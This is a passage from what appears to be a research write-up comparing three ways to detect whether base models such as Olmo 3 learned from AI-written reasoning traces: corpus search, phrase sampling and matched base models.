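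**Searching the corpus** gives the most specific evidence, since it can show which documents contain traces and how they begin. It requires a published corpus, such as Olmo 3's, so it can't be used for V3-Base or Qwen3. The search is much easier when the developer has labelled the synthetic data, but a trace that someone copied onto a web page may have no label.

**Looking for trace-like phrases in sampled text** works on any model that one can run, but both its positive and negative results are unreliable. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out of their list because it produced too many false positives, and even "check again" matched ordinary trial and error with numbers in one solution. A phrase can also be rare by default but easy to elicit. After the "chicken" edit, the probability that Olmo would follow the blank line with "Okay" fell from 15% to about one in two million, although the model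 had trained on just as many reasoning traces. Sampling several different openings would make this test more sensitive, but would not identify who wrote the text the model learned from.

**Matched base models** are the best test of how much the traces matter. A researcher repeats the mid-training with other text in place of the traces, as suggested for Olmo 3, and then gives both copies the same RL. At the scale of the "chicken" experiment, each copy would take about 300 hours on one H100 chip, before any RL. Seed-OSS already comes with such a pair, though the match is less exact. If the replacement text contains less mathematics than the traces, the copy trained on it may do worse for that reason alone. If it consists of human solutions, the comparison measures only what the traces add beyond those solutions. Both copies would also share any AI-written text already in the pretraining data,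 so the test can't show how a model trained without such text would respond to RL.
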